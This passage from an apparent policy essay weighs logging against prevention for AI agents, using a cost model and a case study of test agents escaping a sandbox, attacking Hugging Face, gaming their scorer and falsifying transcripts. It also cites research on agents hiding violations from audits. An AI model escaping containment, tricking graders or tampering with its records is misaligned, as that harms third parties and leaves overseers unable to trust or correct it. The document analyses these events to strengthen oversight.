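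The Code of Practice calls for a description of the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. When Ezell and colleagues reviewed its third draft, the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to use. They recommend including some of this information in the incident report and having developers and deployers keep other material for investigators who request it. That seems better than trying to fit everything into a report due within days.

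### Standards and official guidance

Standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, which circulated as a draft in 2025, covers logging by AI systems. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a standard does not give a company a legal presumption that its logs comply until the EU formally recognises the finished version.

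Some technical drafts require more than the statutes do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records for agents, but it creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing where an email went. The software security group OWASP recommends logging those details.

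In May 2026 guidance on agentic AI, six national cyber agencies warned of deleted audit trails, the danger that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing agents. They note that the practices behind these principles vary in maturity, and that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. An investigator may therefore have to collect records from several organizations, and the statutes do little to ensure that those records can be combined.

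### Privacy and cost

An agent's log can include anything the agent read, such as private emails or medical files. Extensive logging therefore creates a second copy of data the company was supposed to protect, and the copy may be easier to steal. It can also let an employer watch its staff closely. Storing and reviewing logs also costs money. The 2026 amendments simplified technical documentation for smaller companies but did not relax Article 12. EU data protection law still applies to the logs, and generally requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

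One option is to log only selected fields. In the worked example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the log holds a hash of each email attachment instead of the attachment itself. An auditor who obtains the document elsewhere can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent sent. However, companies must choose the fields before they know what will go wrong.

Restricting access to logs preserves more evidence than deleting them sooner. Ezell and colleagues' proposal would keep sensitive material out of public reports while leaving it available to investigators, and the AI Office may use what it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the Act. But access rules don't reduce the cost of storage and may not stop a thief. Deleting logs sooner helps with both problems but destroys evidence of harms that take a long time to surface.

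A reasonable compromise would be to delete the full content of an agent's work fairly soon, keep a less detailed record of its actions for longer, and suspend deletion when someone reports an incident. The AI Office can already stop deletion by ordering a company to retain data, though this only preserves data that still exists when the order arrives.

### Recording in addition to prevention

The statutes do not cite the 1975 principle, and they generally require records in addition to prevention. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems also need risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and deployers must suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk. California and New York do not make developers obtain a licence before releasing a model, but both require large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues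 conclude that efforts to prevent harm are not enough on their own, and add research on society's resilience to their existing work on prevention.

Article 26 makes a partial exception for police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect or convicted person. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours late. They must document each use, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. For a short time, then, documentation and later review take the place of prior permission. The police still may not use the system for untargeted searches or make a decision that harms someone legally based on its output alone. Deletion is an incomplete remedy, because the officers will remember whom the system identified.

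## When a record can replace prevention

Whether a record can replace prevention depends largely on whether the harm can be repaired, which is the one condition that logging cannot improve. When the police delete the data from an unauthorised facial recognition search, they repair only part of the harm, and a better log of the search would not repair the rest.

### A simple cost model

A rough calculation makes the trade-off clearer. The model is only an illustration with invented figures, and none of the authors discussed so far proposed it. Suppose a company is choosing between recording one kind of compromise and preventing it. Let:

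- p be the chance of a compromise without prevention, and p′ the chance that remains with it;
- L be the loss if nobody discovers the compromise in time, and R the loss if somebody does;
- q be the chance of timely discovery;
- C_r and C_p be the costs of recording and prevention.

The expected costs are then:

Recording: C_r + p(qR + (1 − q)L)

Prevention: C_p + p′L

Three of the four conditions determine q, which is the chance that the compromise leaves a record, times the chance that the record survives, times the chance that someone reads it in time. The fourth condition, repair, determines how far R falls below L.

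This example uses p = 0.1, p′ = 0.01, L = 1,000,000, R = 50,000, C_r = 5,000 and C_p = 40,000. If q is 0.9, the average loss from a compromise is 145,000 (0.9 × 50,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000). Multiplying that by p and adding 5,000 for logging gives 19,500.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Prevention | 50,000 |
| Recording, q = 0.9 | 19,500 |
| Recording, q = 0.45 | 62,250 |
| Recording, harm beyond repair (R = L) | 105,000, whatever q is |

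Recording is cheaper than prevention here only if q is above about 0.58. Even if capture, survival and timely reading each succeed 80% of the time, q is only 0.51. If the harm is beyond repair, the company would save 5,000 by doing nothing.

The company could also pay for both prevention and the log. At q = 0.9, adding the log lowers the expected cost from 50,000 to 46,450. At q = 0.45, it raises the cost slightly, to 50,725, because prevention leaves few compromises for the log to reveal. A log that is well worth having instead of prevention can therefore add little when used alongside it.

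### Harm that can and cannot be undone

An agent that wrongly edits a spreadsheet does little harm if the company keeps backups that the agent cannot reach. Restoring the old version may take a few minutes, while having a person approve every edit would probably take longer. But how soon someone must catch the error depends on what people do with the spreadsheet. If staff spend a month sending invoices based on it, restoring the file will not recall the invoices.

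A company can make a stolen password worthless by changing it, much as the owners of the leaked tactical plan could draw up another, but it can't stop stolen model weights from working for the thief. Early discovery still helps somewhat, because the company can warn the authorities and prepare for misuse. But with the figures above and q at 0.9, recording is cheaper than prevention only if timely discovery avoids at least 61% of the loss, which seems unlikely for weights. An alarm that interrupts the copying would help far more, but it would count as prevention, not recording.

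If someone uses a model's advice to kill people, no record can undo the deaths, so R equals L for those victims. A record of an earlier step may still prevent the deaths. The conversation in which the model gave the advice is itself a compromise, and someone who reads the log soon enough might alert the police. Logging can replace the model's refusal to give the advice only if somebody reliably reads the log before the attack, and the attacker chooses when that happens.

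Expected cost is also a poor guide when the losses fall on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low and spend too little on prevention.

### Deterrence and concealment

The values of p and q are fixed in the model, but an agent may behave differently if it expects someone to check its record. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses how random audits affect agents that can hide misconduct and alter records.

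A standard result in economics is that misconduct stops when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a violation is worth 10 points to an agent and auditors check one run in 100, any penalty above 1,000 points should deter it. Penalties for people can only be so large, because people have limited wealth and can turn down a job. An AI developer writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes, so rare audits could be enough.

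A record can deter violations only if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs the auditors will check. If the agent can always erase the evidence, the expected penalty is zero, however large the stated penalty is. The developer then has to make violations less rewarding, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping, or make concealment less worthwhile.

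More auditing deters some violations, but it also gives an agent that goes ahead anyway more reason to hide what it did. In the cost model, both p and q fall. Suppose extra audits halve p to 0.05, and better concealment halves q from 0.9 to 0.45. The expected cost rises from 19,500 to 33,625, not counting the cost of the audits. The chance that the company discovers a violation in time drops by three quarters, from 9% to 2.25%, so managers who judge the audits by the number of violations found may think they are succeeding.

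These figures are invented too. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) rightly stresses that Gans and Holden's result is a theoretical prediction. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It finds that a more credible check on how agents got their answers gives them a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence, but adds that this is not an argument against auditing. It also discusses honeytokens, pieces of false data that defenders plant to expose an intruder, much like the fake flaws Hollingworth proposed in 1973. Agents that know honeytokens might exist may be more cautious, even where there are none.

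*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) logged every action where the agents could not tamper with the record. The agents' own reports were much less reliable. Only 30% of those examined for concealment clearly explained the conflict the agent had faced, and over 20% presented code that violated the specification as though it complied. However, a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model, which suggests that prevention can sometimes take less work than any audit.

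### Repairing this failure or preventing the next

The model also leaves out learning. An incident report may help a company or its competitors prevent the next failure without limiting the harm from this one. This benefit differs from the 1975 idea, in which knowing about a loss helps limit that same loss.

People can learn from a record long after it is too late to repair the harm. A log read a year late is useless for restoring a file but may still reveal the flaw that let an agent damage it. Learning usually requires more detail than repair, though. The owners of a leaked plan can replace it once they know it leaked, but to prevent another leak they have to find out how it happened. Much of the law on incident reports makes more sense as a way of learning than of repairing harm, since a report that arrives 15 days after discovery will often be too late to limit the damage.

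### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test of compromise recording because prevention failed and several records survived.

OpenAI gave its account in a technical report that August. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and revoked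 the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

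OpenAI began to investigate its own agents only after a 19 July alert about unusual activity on its systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert.

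OpenAI failed mostly at discovery. The early records survived, and people read them before the attack, but nobody with enough authority understood what they meant. For q to be high, the reader has to recognise the danger and be able to stop the agent.

| Record | Who wrote it | What it helped to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Log of more than 17,000 attacker events | Hugging Face held it, but its disclosure does not name the system that wrote it | The timeline, the stolen credentials, and which activity was a decoy |
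| Security alerts | OpenAI's monitoring tools | That something was wrong on OpenAI's systems |
| More than 70,000 messages and files on the message board | The agents | How the agents shared information and divided the work |
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI's evaluation software, though agents falsified parts of some | What individual agents did and how they reasoned |
| Files in an outside account | The agents | That both companies were investigating the same attack |

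Hugging Face's log provided a separate record because OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have any access to the systems that held it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse the log in hours instead of days. At first, the safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one, so the company had to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

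OpenAI also invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. Their instructions had made clear which method they were allowed to use.

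The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, though OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on their search for solutions to the tasks. Even a detailed record that includes the agents' written reasoning can leave their motives open to dispute.

Wijk and colleagues had two records, so they could check for gaps. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' software environments had restarted. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

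The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they got their answers, so many looked for ways to falsify or delete them, as Gans and Holden's theory predicts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of tool calls, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings may be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts.

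Several things remained unknown:

- **Whether agents altered the message board.** Wijk and colleagues saw no successful attempt and thought it unlikely. But agents had administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it only on 20 July.
- **Whether agents edited transcripts afterwards.** The researchers found no case of this but could not rule it out.
- **What agents said elsewhere.** Some exchanged information through outside services that the main records did not cover.
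- **Why the early warnings failed.** OpenAI's investigation process was outside the researchers' remit, so they did not independently assess its response.

The researchers also could not read all the records themselves. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, analyse them. It made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Hall and Thompson (2026) emphasise in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had a remarkable amount of evidence but had to trust one AI's account of what other AIs had done.

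Discovery of the intrusion allowed Hugging Face to revoke credentials, rebuild the affected machines and close the flaws the agents had used to get in, even before it knew who the attacker was. But the agents had already copied four private code repositories and a private dataset, and one had put a small number of private records in a public dataset. OpenAI can delete its own copies, but it can't undo the disclosure to any outsider who read the public records.

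Repair can also make it harder to learn from an incident. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the research model that had done most of the damage. This was a sensible precaution, but it came four days before the outside researchers arrived. METR has since asked for investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and reproduce their behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants them to be able to interview staff and search the training data. A company would have to preserve a dangerous model securely for investigators to run it.

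### Relying on records when prevention is out of reach

Recording is most attractive when prevention barely works. If the company in the example spends 40,000 on prevention and p falls only from 0.1 to 0.08, the expected cost is 120,000. Even the poor record, with q at 0.45, costs about half as much.

Companies that use capable agents may well be in this position. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to escape an environment built to contain them, and OpenAI concluded that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust. Tighter restrictions also make agents less useful. A small outside recorder, such as the one in *Hearsay*, is probably easier to protect than everything an agent can reach.

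The case for relying on records is much stronger when they are read quickly. OpenAI now has software that examines agents' reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for, and staff had not stopped the evaluation after an alert in June.

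Relying on records is hardest to justify for irreversible harm, because even perfect discovery would not help the victims. For other harms, nobody knows q. Suppose ten compromises occur, and a company finds four in time, finds one too late and never learns of the other five. From the five it knows about, it will calculate q as 0.8, when the true figure is 0.4. In the example, recording would appear to cost 29,000, much less than prevention, but would actually cost 67,000. The company can stage compromises to test its staff, though these may not resemble those a capable agent would devise.

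The value of q is also unlikely to stay constant. The UK's AI Security Institute interviewed researchers about auditing, monitoring and incident investigation, and expects many of the properties these methods rely on to erode unless developers act to preserve them. More monitoring may not compensate. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) modelled regulators and firms and found that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people have to review whatever the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as the number of violations it detects.

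OpenAI responded to the July attack with preventive measures as well as better records. It removed the shared server from the research environment, restricted agents' network access, required stronger isolation for risky work and expanded its monitoring.
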